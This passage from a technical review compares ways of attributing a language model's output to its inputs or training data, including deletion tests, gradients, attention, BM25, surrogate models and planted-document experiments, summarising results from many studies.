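Suppose "shellfish" is one token, and the rest of the prompt makes "shellfish" and "gluten" equally likely. If "Casa Verde" has probability 0.90 with "shellfish" and 0.30 with "gluten", the average is 0.60 and the score is $\ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41$. If the rest of the prompt makes "shellfish" 99% likely, the score drops to 0.007. Marginalising therefore gives a score near zero to a word that the surrounding text implies, which is the same problem that duplicates cause. It is also hard to apply to whole sources, because the number of possible replacements grows exponentially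 with length.

Another option is to keep the deletion test but compare each result with chance. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) keep the 20% of words that a method ranks highest, remove the others, and check how often the kept words preserve the model's original prediction better than random sets of the same number of words. They remove words in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with words from other examples. They test attention and gradient scores on four English classification tasks, using seven models with up to 8 billion parameters.

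Under deletion, the scores did worse than random words in 18 of 56 cases, mostly with gradients. Switching from deletion to replacement changed the conclusion about attention in 5 of 28 cases. In the most extreme case, attention beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. But replacement isn't always the stricter test. On long film reviews, most models got better results with it, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves so little normal text. Replacement doesn't produce natural text either, because the replacement words don't form sentences.

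The comparison with random words matters because almost any large deletion harms the model's prediction. Basu and Chakraborty also scored the reasoning steps of ten models on six tasks. Raw comprehensiveness and the comparison with random selections disagreed in 44% of cases, and raw comprehensiveness was more favourable in nearly all of these. One model's steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but scored higher than only 19% of random selections.

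Comparisons can also be unfair when methods remove different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses this by adjusting for the expected loss. For attribution to sources, the equivalent precaution is to compare the effect of deleting each top-ranked passage with that of deleting random passages of similar length, and to repeat the test with neutral text in place of the deleted passage. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between two kinds of edit as stronger evidence than a high score on one, and recommend reporting both results when the edits disagree.

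## Comparisons of gradient, attention and text-match scores with ablation

Gradients, attention weights and word-overlap scores usually take less compute than ablation, but they measure reliance only if they predict how changing the input affects the model's output. One way to test this is to compute both the score and the ablation effect for the same inputs and see whether they agree.

### Integrated gradients in reasoning models

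In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two models that write out their reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The models read a personal story and judged whether its author was in the wrong. Half of the prompts added a remark from the user, who thought the author was in the wrong. Im and colleagues held each response fixed and recorded how the remark changed the model's next-token probabilities.

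They then trained a small network to imitate that change. At a middle layer, the network adds an edit to the model's hidden state at every token to move the model's predictions for one prompt towards its predictions for the other. They used integrated gradients, with 16 steps from no edits to all edits, to divide the credit for this shift among the tokens. For comparison, they ablated one edit by setting it to zero, kept the rest and reran the later layers.

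For each response, Im and colleagues took the five edits with the largest gradient scores and five others at random. They computed the Spearman correlation between the scores and the ablation effects, which is 1 if both put the ten edits in the same order. The median correlation was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. A much simpler score, the size of each edit, gave 0.36 and 0.53.

These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because half of the edits were chosen for their extreme scores. If the five top-scoring edits had the five largest effects, but the scores ordered the edits within each group of five no better than chance, the expected correlation would still be about 0.76. The results therefore suggest that integrated gradients can often pick out the important edits, but they are little evidence that the method ranks the ordinary ones correctly. When Im and colleagues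 included every token, for ten responses per model, the agreement was weaker. They suspect this is mainly because most tokens have scores near zero, where noise determines the order.

The results also depend on the gradient method. RelP, which changes how gradients pass through some of the model's layers, reached only 0.18 and 0.16 in the same test.

These results concern edits to hidden states, so they are indirect evidence about scores for input text. But they reveal a problem for text matching, because a remark's influence can pass through tokens that have no words in common with it. Many of the highest scores fell on spaces, line breaks and punctuation, along with the words of the question. In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents were in the top 5% of scores for their response. Im and colleagues checked this in the original models by swapping the hidden states at such tokens between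 the two prompts. This reproduced 16% of the remark's effect in Gemma and 19% in DeepSeek, well above the result for the same number of random tokens.

Attribution methods can agree with each other more closely than they match the effects of interventions. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, for their role in judging film reviews. With a small neural network as the classifier, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect of changing a feature, and they didn't reliably predict the effect's direction. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the scores explained the classifier, whereas the interventions measured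 GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

### Tests where the answer reveals its source

Agreement with ablation is an imperfect standard, because deleting a passage does not always show that the model was following it. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using questions whose answers identify the source.

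The researchers first asked each model a question with no passage, to find out what it would answer from memory. Then they added passages that each contained a different answer. For example, a model might answer "Newport" when asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. One invented passage puts the club's headquarters in Ankara, and another in Calgary. If the model now answers "Ankara", it has followed the first passage.

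Sun and colleagues used four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They tested four settings: one passage that contradicts the model's memory, one irrelevant passage that contains a tempting wrong answer, two contradicting passages, and one passage of each kind.

The study tested four methods. Feature ablation replaced one token at a time with padding and measured the change in the answer's logit. Integrated gradients used 10 steps, starting from an input made entirely of padding. The attention method used one influential head in the last layer. The fourth method, MechLight, was introduced in the study and draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. It finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer and uses that head's attention weights as scores.

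In the table, "uncertainty removed" measures how much the five highest token scores in each passage help predict which source the model used. The last column is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the answer's token in the passage, which is 1 if that token always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

| Method | Passage or memory? Uncertainty removed | Which of two passages? Uncertainty removed | Which token? MRR, one contradicting passage |
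| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MechLight | 16.5% | **24.9%** | **0.345** |
| Feature ablation | **19.8%** | 17.9% | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | About 9% | Little | 0.310 |
| Attention | About 9% | Little | 0.147 |

Sun and colleagues rank MechLight first overall and feature ablation second for identifying the source. The methods in the table remove at most a quarter of the uncertainty, so it would not be safe to rely on any of them when telling a user which document the model used.

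Feature ablation worked best on short passages and did badly on long ones, where it often failed to rank the answer's token in the top ten. A long passage may repeat its false answer, and replacing one copy with padding then leaves the others in place.

Integrated gradients were second best at finding the answer's token but nearly useless for telling which passage the model had used, or whether it had used one at all. This may be partly because the tests for passages use the five highest scores, so a method that ranks the answer's token well but spreads its other high scores across both passages will do poorly.

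All four methods had a position bias when the input contained two long passages. Feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the passage nearer the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The biases remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so the content doesn't cause them.

MechLight's lead comes partly from the test's design. Choosing a head requires both the model's answer and the rival answer, and the choice depends on whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. In this experiment, that information is enough on its own to identify the source. A user with an ordinary answer and ten retrieved documents usually has no rival answer to supply.

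A plain text search would probably have beaten all four methods, because each candidate answer is meant to appear in only one passage and the model wouldn't have given it from memory. Word overlap works under these conditions. Sun and colleagues' experiment is therefore a good way to find faults in gradients and attention, but it can't show that they improve on word matching.

The usual deletion tests, run on two models, would have been misleading. On Qwen2.5-7B with one contradicting passage, attention had the highest comprehensiveness of the four methods on both datasets tested (for example, 127.9 against 122.7 for feature ablation on questions about capital cities), yet it was among the worst at identifying the source.

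### Word matching and gradients on training documents

The most direct comparison between word matching and gradients comes from research on training data, where the sources are the documents a model learned from. True ablation there takes a huge amount of computation, because the model must be retrained once for each document removed.

Gradient methods estimate the effect instead. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the model's loss on a text $z$, with weights $\theta$. If the model takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on document $z$, its loss on a query $z_q$ falls by approximately

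$$\eta \, \nabla_\theta L(z_q, \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

TracIn, an early method of this kind, adds up this product over several points in training. A high score means that learning from the document also made the model better at the query.

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first quantitative benchmark for finding the training examples from which a model learned a fact. They chose facts that the model mT5-base couldn't state, then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that expressed them. If the model could then state a fact, it had presumably learned the fact from those sentences, so a good method should rank them first.

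BM25 reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.776. TracIn, a gradient method, reached 0.486 with snapshots of the model from fine-tuning and 0.624 with snapshots from its original training. BM25 scored higher even though TracIn ranked only a small pool of candidates that always included the right sentences.

The result reversed for invented facts. Akyürek and colleagues made up entities that each had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and reworded the relations between them so that the query and the training text shared fewer words. TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.877. Among the top ten sentences, 99.5% of TracIn's were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. *FASTTRACK* (2024) likewise reports that paraphrasing greatly reduces BM25's precision and recall. In one of its examples, the second passage BM25 retrieved contradicted the query.

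Invented facts also avoid a problem that Akyürek and colleagues call saturation. If a model has already learned a fact, its loss on that fact is close to zero, and so is the gradient. A likelihood drop is also close to zero when the model can answer from parametric knowledge.

These experiments count a document as correct if it states the fact, so they test whether the document supports the fact as much as whether it influenced the model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and searched all of it for passages relevant to 5,415 facts. A typical query is "Carleton College is located in the following country", with "USA" as the answer.

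TrackStar, a gradient method, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, reduces the weight of components common to the whole task, and scales every gradient to the same length. A passage's score is the similarity between its gradient and the query's.

Chang and colleagues measured support by having another model judge whether a retrieved passage stated the fact. They measured influence with a "tail-patch" test. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, then averaged this change over the top ten passages. They repeated both tests on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state.

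| Ranking method | C4: MRR for stating the fact | C4: change in probability | Wikipedia: MRR for stating the fact | Wikipedia: change in probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | **0.687** | +0.83 points | 0.592 | +0.41 points |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | +0.54 points | **0.620** | +0.31 points |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 0.338 | **+2.11 points** | 0.365 | **+0.90 points** |
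| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | – | +0.52 points |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages in C4 that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much. Even sentences that do state the fact (last row) had less effect than TrackStar's passages, many of which don't state it.

Some of those choices make sense if the model was guessing. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", and TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may guess from the link between names and nationalities when it knows nothing about the person. Other choices were noise, such as a podcast advertisement for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

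The circularity objection to deletion tests applies here too. A gradient score estimates the effect of a training step, and the tail-patch test measures that effect by taking one, so TrackStar has an advantage over BM25. That similarity isn't enough to do well on the test, because without the scaling to equal length and the adjustment for common components, the gradient product raised the probability by only 0.04 points on C4.

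The tail-patch test also measures the effect of training on a passage *again*, because the model had already trained on all of C4 twice. Repeating the passage from which the model first learned a fact might barely change its prediction, even though removing that passage and retraining could change it a lot. Chang and colleagues use the test because full retraining is infeasible. Their results show convincingly that stating a fact and changing the prediction are different properties, but not that TrackStar finds the documents from which the model learned its facts.

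The gap may be smaller for better models. TrackStar's top passages contained the fact more often as Chang and colleagues increased the model's size from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as they trained it longer.

Exact matching of long phrases has the same limit as BM25. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's training data that match parts of its output word for word. Its developers warn users not to interpret the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. A match does show that the phrase was in the training data, so the model could have copied it.

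### Scores borrowed from another model

Some commercial services provide neither a model's weights nor its log-probabilities, so their users can't compute gradients, attention scores or likelihood drops. They can instead give the same input to an open model and use its scores as a substitute, much as AttriBoT uses a smaller model to save compute. This is riskier when the original model is closed, because nobody outside the company can compare the two models' internal workings.

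Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how well such scores transfer between models. They used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all of which return at least some log-probabilities. Most of their results come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn, recorded the change in the log-odds of "True" over "False", and compared these changes between every pair of models.

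The measure of agreement between two models is $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median over 55 pairs of models was 0.451 for sentences (a correlation of about 0.67) and 0.168 for single words (about 0.41). The models agreed better on the answers themselves, with a median of 0.718.

Random variation in the commercial services doesn't explain the disagreement. When Chlenski and colleagues ran the same models repeatedly, the results were consistent enough that agreement between models could have reached an $r^2$ of at least 0.913. For a baseline, they shuffled the scores among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the models had given the same answers. This left an $r^2$ of 0.175, mostly because deleting the question affects every model in a similar way. For sentences in the passage alone, $r^2$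 was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the models do share a good deal of sensitivity to content.

AttriBoT's small and large Llama models agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Their shared model family doesn't fully explain this, since the median $r^2$ between Llama-3.1-8B and three larger Llama models on BoolQ was only 0.450. The difference in tasks probably matters more, because AttriBoT's questions usually depend on facts in a few sources, whereas a yes-or-no judgement can depend on the wording of the question or on something the passage leaves out.

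#### Attention transfers, but predicts little

Average attention to each sentence was similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's ablation scores.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because attention weights are never negative and ablation scores can be. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared attention with the absolute size of the ablation effect. Attention then explained about 20% of the variation over all sentences, and 14% within the passage. So attention carries some information about how much a sentence matters, but almost none about which answer it supports. This is a reason to learn a weight for each attention head, as AT2 does, instead of averaging over the heads.

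#### When a surrogate works

The averages combine prompts with very different results. Chlenski and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential passage sentence in 82% of the top third of prompts, but in only 47% of the rest. In the top third, the sentence that shared the most words with the question was GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time, compared with 29% for a sentence chosen at random.

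Word overlap does quite well here, possibly because a "True" answer in BoolQ is usually stated in one sentence that tends to repeat the question's words. The surrogate answered "True" to between 82% and 86% of the prompts in the top third. A "False" answer often depends on what the passage doesn't contain, which no single deletion can reveal.

The surrogate's confidence did not help in choosing when to trust it. Chlenski and colleagues tried two surrogates on six targets, and the surrogate's most confident answers did not have a higher rate of matching top sentences in any of the twelve pairs.

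A surrogate is also a poor guide to mistakes it doesn't make itself. When a target model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, their top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the favourable third. This is a serious weakness for auditing, because people often want to explain a model's mistakes.

#### Surrogates for agent actions

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. They study AI agents that use tools, for example to cancel a flight reservation. An auditor might ask which policy permitted the cancellation, or where the reservation number came from. These questions concern the same action but have different answers. Their benchmark, A³Bench, contains 1,396 such questions, each labelled with the step in the agent's record where the relevant information first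 appeared.

Their method runs on surrogate models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. It compares the agent's action with an alternative that omits the part being examined, such as proceeding without the reservation number. It then computes how sensitive the surrogate's preference between the two is to each token of the record, giving more weight to tokens that resemble the auditor's question.

With the surrogate Granite 3.3-2B, this method reached an MRR of 0.694 for the labelled source, compared with 0.493 for ContextCite and 0.448 for leave-one-out. But the ablation methods had no access to the auditor's question, so they couldn't know which part of the action to explain. A fairer comparison uses a simpler version of the gradient score that also ignores the question:

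| Surrogate | Leave-one-out | Gradient, without the question | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.564 | 0.370 | 0.571 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 0.448 | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.460 | 0.572 | 0.668 |

The simple gradient does better than leave-one-out on two of the three surrogates and much worse on the third. Much of the full method's advantage comes from its access to the question.

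The researchers also tested whether a surrogate has to behave like the agent. They took a set of actions by Qwen3.5-9B, gave the same requests to other models, and measured how often the tool calls matched. Accuracy at finding the labelled source didn't rise steadily with this agreement. Two Granite models reproduced the actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, but they found the labelled sources more accurately with the full method.

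#### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' results mostly don't conflict, because they test surrogates against different things. Chlenski and colleagues test reliance by comparing a surrogate's ablation scores with the target model's own. A³Bench's labels record where information appears in the visible history, which Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues explicitly distinguish from causes inside the acting model. For example, a person could find where a reservation number first appeared by reading the history carefully, without knowing anything about the agent's model.

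The Granite result supports this interpretation. If the labels measured what Qwen3.5-9B relied on, its own scores should have an advantage. Other models did better, which suggests that doing well on the benchmark depends on skill at tracing information through a record.

The studies also differ on whether a model that behaves more like the target is a better surrogate for it. On BoolQ, pairs of models that agreed more on answers also agreed more on ablation scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs. A³Bench showed no such steady relationship. One would expect this difference if a surrogate's resemblance to the target matters for measuring the target's reliance on its inputs but not for finding supporting evidence.

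Some of the answers marked wrong on A³Bench may correctly identify what the model relied on. For questions about where a value came from, 73.3% of the system's wrong answers pointed to a later mention of the same information. In one case, an agent looked up a ZIP code at step 12, used it again at step 17, and then entered it in a new address. The labeled source is step 12, but the agent's model could have copied the code from step 17. Deleting either mention alone might have no effect. One could instead put a different ZIP code in each of the two steps, rerun the agent's model (GPT-4.1), and see which code it enters.

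## Experiments with planted documents and misleading distractors

Researchers can control where an answer appears by building the input themselves. They choose a question, plant a known number of documents that contain the answer, and fill the rest of the input with distractors, which don't. They then check whether a score ranks the planted documents above the distractors. A document counts as correct if its text contains the answer, so the test avoids deletion tests' built-in bias towards leave-one-out. But the results depend heavily on the choice of distractors.

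### Unrelated distractors and look-alikes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of distractor in *The Laws of Context Allocation*. They used ambiguous questions from ASQA, which have several correct answers, and questions from QAMPARI, which have long lists of answers. Each input contained two planted documents with different correct answers, shuffled among distractors for a total of 3 to 24 documents. A document counted as answer-bearing if it contained an accepted form of an answer word for word. Only about a fifth of the ASQA questions and a third of the QAMPARI questions had enough suitable documents.

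Their leave-one-out score is the drop in likelihood per token, with negative drops set to zero and the rest converted to shares. They compared it with two relevance scores, BM25 with the question as the search query and the cosine similarity between embeddings of the question and the document.

In the first version of the test, the distractors came from searches for unrelated questions. In the second, they came from a search for the same question but didn't contain or imply a correct answer. The table shows the AUROC for finding the planted documents:

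| Score | Unrelated distractors, 24 documents | Same-question distractors, 3 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | Close to 1.0 | 0.444 |
| Question-document cosine | Close to 1.0 | 0.484 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.829 | **0.876** |

The difference in input size between the two columns doesn't explain the reversal. With 24 documents and same-question distractors, leave-one-out still scored 0.824, almost the same as with unrelated distractors.

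The reversal happens because BM25 and cosine similarity measure whether a document is about the question. With unrelated distractors, only the planted documents are about the question, so a score can pick them out perfectly without any information about the answer or the model. With same-question distractors, every document is about the question because a search engine selected them for that, and the remaining differences in similarity have little to do with which documents contain the answer.

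Suppose someone asks "When did the stadium open?" and the input contains three passages. The table counts shared words after removing stop words and reducing "opened" to "open".

| Passage | Words shared with the question | Recall for the answer "1932" | Recall for the answer "The stadium opened in 1932" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The stadium was finished in time for the 1932 Games | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
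| Beetroot grows best in light soil | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The stadium will open a car park | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

Matching against the question easily separates the first passage from the one about beetroot, but it ranks the car park above both.

Similarity to the question can still help identify which search results contain an answer. In the original results for ASQA, 47% of the passages the search engine ranked in the top five contained a correct answer, compared with 21% of those ranked 11 to 30. The scores near 0.5 therefore apply to these constructed inputs, not necessarily to ordinary search results.

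### Word overlap with the answer

The scores that failed compare the document with the question, while the overlap scores that memory systems use, such as unigram recall, compare it with the answer. Liu and colleagues don't report an answer-overlap score for the same-question distractors, so BM25's failure there is only weak evidence about answer overlap.

Answer overlap would probably do very well on short, correct answers, because the labels also come from matching answer strings. A bare "1932", for example, would match a planted document and none of the distractors. The high score would then follow from the design of the test, much as high comprehensiveness follows from the design of leave-one-out. Results for full-sentence answers are harder to predict. In the stadium example, unigram recall ranks the right passage first for "1932" but ranks the car park passage first for "The stadium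 opened in 1932". An experiment with answers of both lengths would be easy to run and would settle this.

### Containing the answer is not the same as being used

Liu and colleagues label their planted documents by content and don't measure whether the model used them, although they describe the documents as causal ground truth. A model may have already learned one of the answers in training, or it may give only one of the two correct answers. In either case, its output may not depend on one of the planted documents, and a faithful score near zero for that document would be counted as a mistake. Such cases could explain some of the gap between leave-one-out's 0.82 to 0.88 and a perfect 1.

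String matching can also be wrong about whether a passage supports an answer. On a benchmark of quotes from documents, Yuan and colleagues tested a similar rule that checked whether each quote contained the numbers and key phrases of a required fact. Judged against human reviewers' decisions, only 21% of its matches were correct, and it found 68% of the quotes that established the fact. In another benchmark, which uses long PDFs, the answer string appeared on none of the evidence pages for 46% of the questions. Many of those questions involve charts and tables. The planted test's labels are probably more accurate, because its questions are answered from ordinary text and its same-question distractors also had to pass a check that they didn't imply the answer.

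### Several documents with the same answer

To test how the scores handle duplicates, which leave-one-out tends to miss, Liu and colleagues filled the input with documents that repeated the planted answers. They also changed the measure of success to the share of planted answers that each score's top two documents covered together, counting any copy of an answer.

Over 1,200 test conditions, leave-one-out's top two documents covered 79.2% of the answers. The gains over a random ranking were:

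| Score | Gain in share of answers covered |
| --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out, deleting the document | +0.144 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing it with neutral text | +0.134 |
| ContextCite | +0.105 |
| BM25 | −0.014 |

BM25's result was not statistically distinguishable from chance. A random ranking covered about 65% of the answers because so many of the documents contained one. Leave-one-out achieved roughly 40% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

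This is an advantage over BM25, but it doesn't show that leave-one-out scores duplicates correctly. If five documents were copies of the first answer and one contained the second, leave-one-out would give the unique document a high score and each copy a score near zero. If any copy ranked second, the top two documents would cover both answers, and the ranking would count as a complete success on the test. But someone who then discarded every low-scoring document could lose all five copies of the first answer.

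Deleting a document shortens the input and moves the documents after it, which could make the answer less likely. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried replacing each document with neutral text of the same length. The gain was almost as large as with deletion. As the number of documents grew, the scores fell at nearly the same rate under both methods (an elasticity of −0.104 with deletion and −0.112 with replacement). Shifts in position therefore don't seem to explain the scores. Replacing a document with neutral text still only removes information, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a document gives a different answer.

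### Distractors that affect the answer

Liu and colleagues counted a document as used if its score exceeded a threshold that 95% of unrelated distractors fell below. They then applied the same threshold to distractors that were about the same question but didn't contain an answer. If the threshold worked equally well for both kinds of distractor, about 5% of these would exceed it.

That is roughly what happened when Liu and colleagues held the answer text fixed across inputs. When the model wrote a new answer for each input, up to 37% of the distractors exceeded the threshold. They attribute this mainly to the wording of the new answers. With more documents in the input, the model wrote longer and more hedged answers, which reduces the likelihood drop per token for reasons unrelated to the documents' influence.

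However, they acknowledge that the distractors may have influenced the new answers. If so, some of the apparent false positives were correct, because the model did rely on documents that lacked the right answer. A distractor added after an answer was written can't have influenced it, so the fixed-answer version is a cleaner test of the score. But people who use these scores usually want to explain an answer that the model wrote with all the documents in its input.

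Research on distracting passages supports this possibility. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage tempts a model to answer a question that the passage can't answer. They gave the model the question $q$ and one passage $p$, told it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage had no answer, and computed

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

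One distracting passage for a question about Abraham Lincoln's birth date says that his son Robert was born on August 1, 1843. A model that answers "1843" has relied on that passage, even though a planted-document test would label the passage a distractor.

Amiraz and colleagues found that passages near the top of search results were more distracting than those further down, even after they excluded every passage with the correct answer. Adding a second model to re-rank the results made the top few even more distracting. When a passage with the answer was present, more distracting passages reduced accuracy more. Distractors retrieved for the same question are therefore the kind most likely to influence the model. However, measuring the distracting effect doesn't involve removing anything, so a model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also gets a high value. They therefore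 use the measure only to compare passages for the same question.

The harm to accuracy can be small with more recent models. In an experiment with 270 questions about long documents, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, added either look-alike documents on the same topic or random documents. The random documents were look-alikes for other questions, so the two kinds had similar lengths. Accuracy was:

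| Documents in the input | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and four random documents | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and four look-alikes | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 mini's results with look-alikes and with random documents differed by about 11 of the 270 questions. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the results for two and four added documents. Gemini did slightly better with the four look-alikes than with the random documents.

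These figures probably understate how often distractors influence an answer, because accuracy doesn't change when a distractor alters the wording or replaces one wrong answer with another, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. Still, they show that it is unsafe to label every document without the answer as unused. To find out how many of the 37% were real errors, one would have to delete the flagged distractors, rerun the model, and compare the answers.

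### Laws that go beyond the evidence

Liu and colleagues make stronger claims than their experiments support. One of their "laws" is that models make less use of each document as the input grows. They estimate that the share of documents used falls by about 0.68% for each 1% increase in the number supplied (an elasticity of −0.68), and they call this decline a fundamental limit on the model's attention.

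An elasticity of −0.68 means that doubling the number of documents multiplies the share used by $2^{-0.68}$, or about 0.62, so the number used rises by about 25%. A model that always used exactly two documents, because only two were relevant, would have an elasticity of −1. The decline is thus consistent with most added documents being unneeded, and doesn't by itself show a limit on attention. The estimate also varied with how much the documents repeated each other, from −0.43 to −0.67 among ordinary search results.

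The other main law is that a model finds more correct answers by reading a few documents at a time over many rounds than by reading them all at once, though most of the gain seems to come from how much the model can write. Twelve responses from two documents each contained 39.7% of the correct answers, while one response from 24 documents contained 25.3%. When Liu and colleagues asked for a single response that listed every supported interpretation, and allowed it as many tokens as the twelve responses together, it contained 38.1%.

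### Using the scores to choose documents

Liu and colleagues also tested whether better attribution scores are useful in practice by building a scheduler that uses the scores to choose documents. The model responds to a question five times, with five documents each time. After each response, the scheduler uses leave-one-out to estimate which documents the model used and gives less weight to other documents on the same subtopics. The scheduler is meant to make the five responses together include as many correct answers as possible.

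Leave-one-out feedback increased the share of correct answers found by 0.014 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.025) compared with assuming that the model used every document equally. Estimating use by embedding similarity gave no gain over the equal-use assumption (difference −0.002, $p = 0.73$). The researchers' explanation is that all documents retrieved for one question resemble the model's answer, so similarity doesn't show which ones the model used.

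The results for Qwen2.5-7B show that the benefit was uneven:

| Feedback | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 (long explanations) | Adapting recipes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | **0.493** | 0.162 | **0.273** | 0.238 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.458 | 0.161 | 0.248 | 0.239 |
| Every document used equally | 0.465 | **0.163** | 0.248 | **0.241** |

Leave-one-out helped on ASQA and ELI5 but made almost no difference on the other two tasks. This is decent evidence that the choice of score can matter, but not that leave-one-out is "indispensable", as the paper claims.

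A simpler method that used no attribution scores did just as well as the scheduler. It moved down the search results, showing the model five new documents each time. When both methods used ordinary text generation, the simpler one found 30.3% of the correct answers across the four tasks and the scheduler found 30.0%. The scheduler's main benefit was that it needed fewer documents, about 11 per question instead of 25, but the extra model runs that leave-one-out requires offset part of that saving.

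Embedding similarity also did better in another of their tests, in which a language model made 858 judgements about which documents supported the answers. Overall, embedding similarity matched these judgements about as well as leave-one-out did, although leave-one-out was better at identifying the main source. Since such a judge can assess only whether a document supports an answer, similarity may be good enough for finding supporting documents and still fail to show which documents the model used.

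### An answer string in an unrelated passage

Planting the answer's exact words where they don't answer the question can also make a score misleading. Brink and colleagues did this to test their classifiers, which use a model's hidden states to predict whether an answer came from the passage or from memory.

In their training examples, the passage included the required name only if the model had failed to recall it from three different prompts. Each example ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel is named", and the researchers recorded the hidden states as the model completed it. One linear classifier used a weighted mix of the model's layers. Another classifier passed a similar mix through a small neural network. From the first token of the answer, both scored a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.93.

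The linear classifier also reached accuracies of 0.92 to nearly 1 on two other sets of questions. However, a classifier could do perfectly on these sets just by detecting whether a passage was present, because every question in one set came with a passage that contained the answer and the other set had no passages. Brink and colleagues ruled out that shortcut by pairing questions that the model could answer from memory with random passages. The linear classifier still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

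In the decoy test, the unrelated passage also contained the correct answer word for word. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear classifier's accuracy was 0.724, and the neural network's was 0.541, close to chance. The two had been almost equally accurate on ordinary examples, so testing on those alone would have missed the difference. Brink and colleagues conclude that the neural network had learned to detect repeated names. An overlap score would do even worse on this test, because it would count the unrelated passage as used every time.

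Another possible explanation is that the model sometimes copied the answer from the decoy. Brink and colleagues assumed that it answered from memory, because it could answer without a passage and the decoy was supposed to be irrelevant, but they didn't check that the decoys were irrelevant. In a separate test, where a relevant passage and the model's memory both held the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. If the model also tends to use a passage that is off the subject, some of the classifier's "errors" in the decoy test were correct.

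The results with random passages also suggest that irrelevant text can influence a model. When the classifier attributed an answer to the irrelevant passage instead of the model's memory, the answer was up to 70% more likely to be wrong.

The labels are more reliable when the passage and the model's memory give different answers, as in the tests by Sun and colleagues. On such a test, the linear classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 across three models. The decoy test could likewise replace the correct name in the decoy with a different one.

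## Experiments that change a fact in the source

When a passage and a model's memory contain the same answer, the wording of the answer can't show which one the model used. Researchers can find out by changing the fact in the passage, asking the question again, and checking whether the answer changes to match.

### Citations that a model adds afterwards

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources, but these experiments are still needed because a model can write an answer from memory and then cite whichever passage agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They describe such a citation as correct but unfaithful, because the document supports the statement but didn't influence it.

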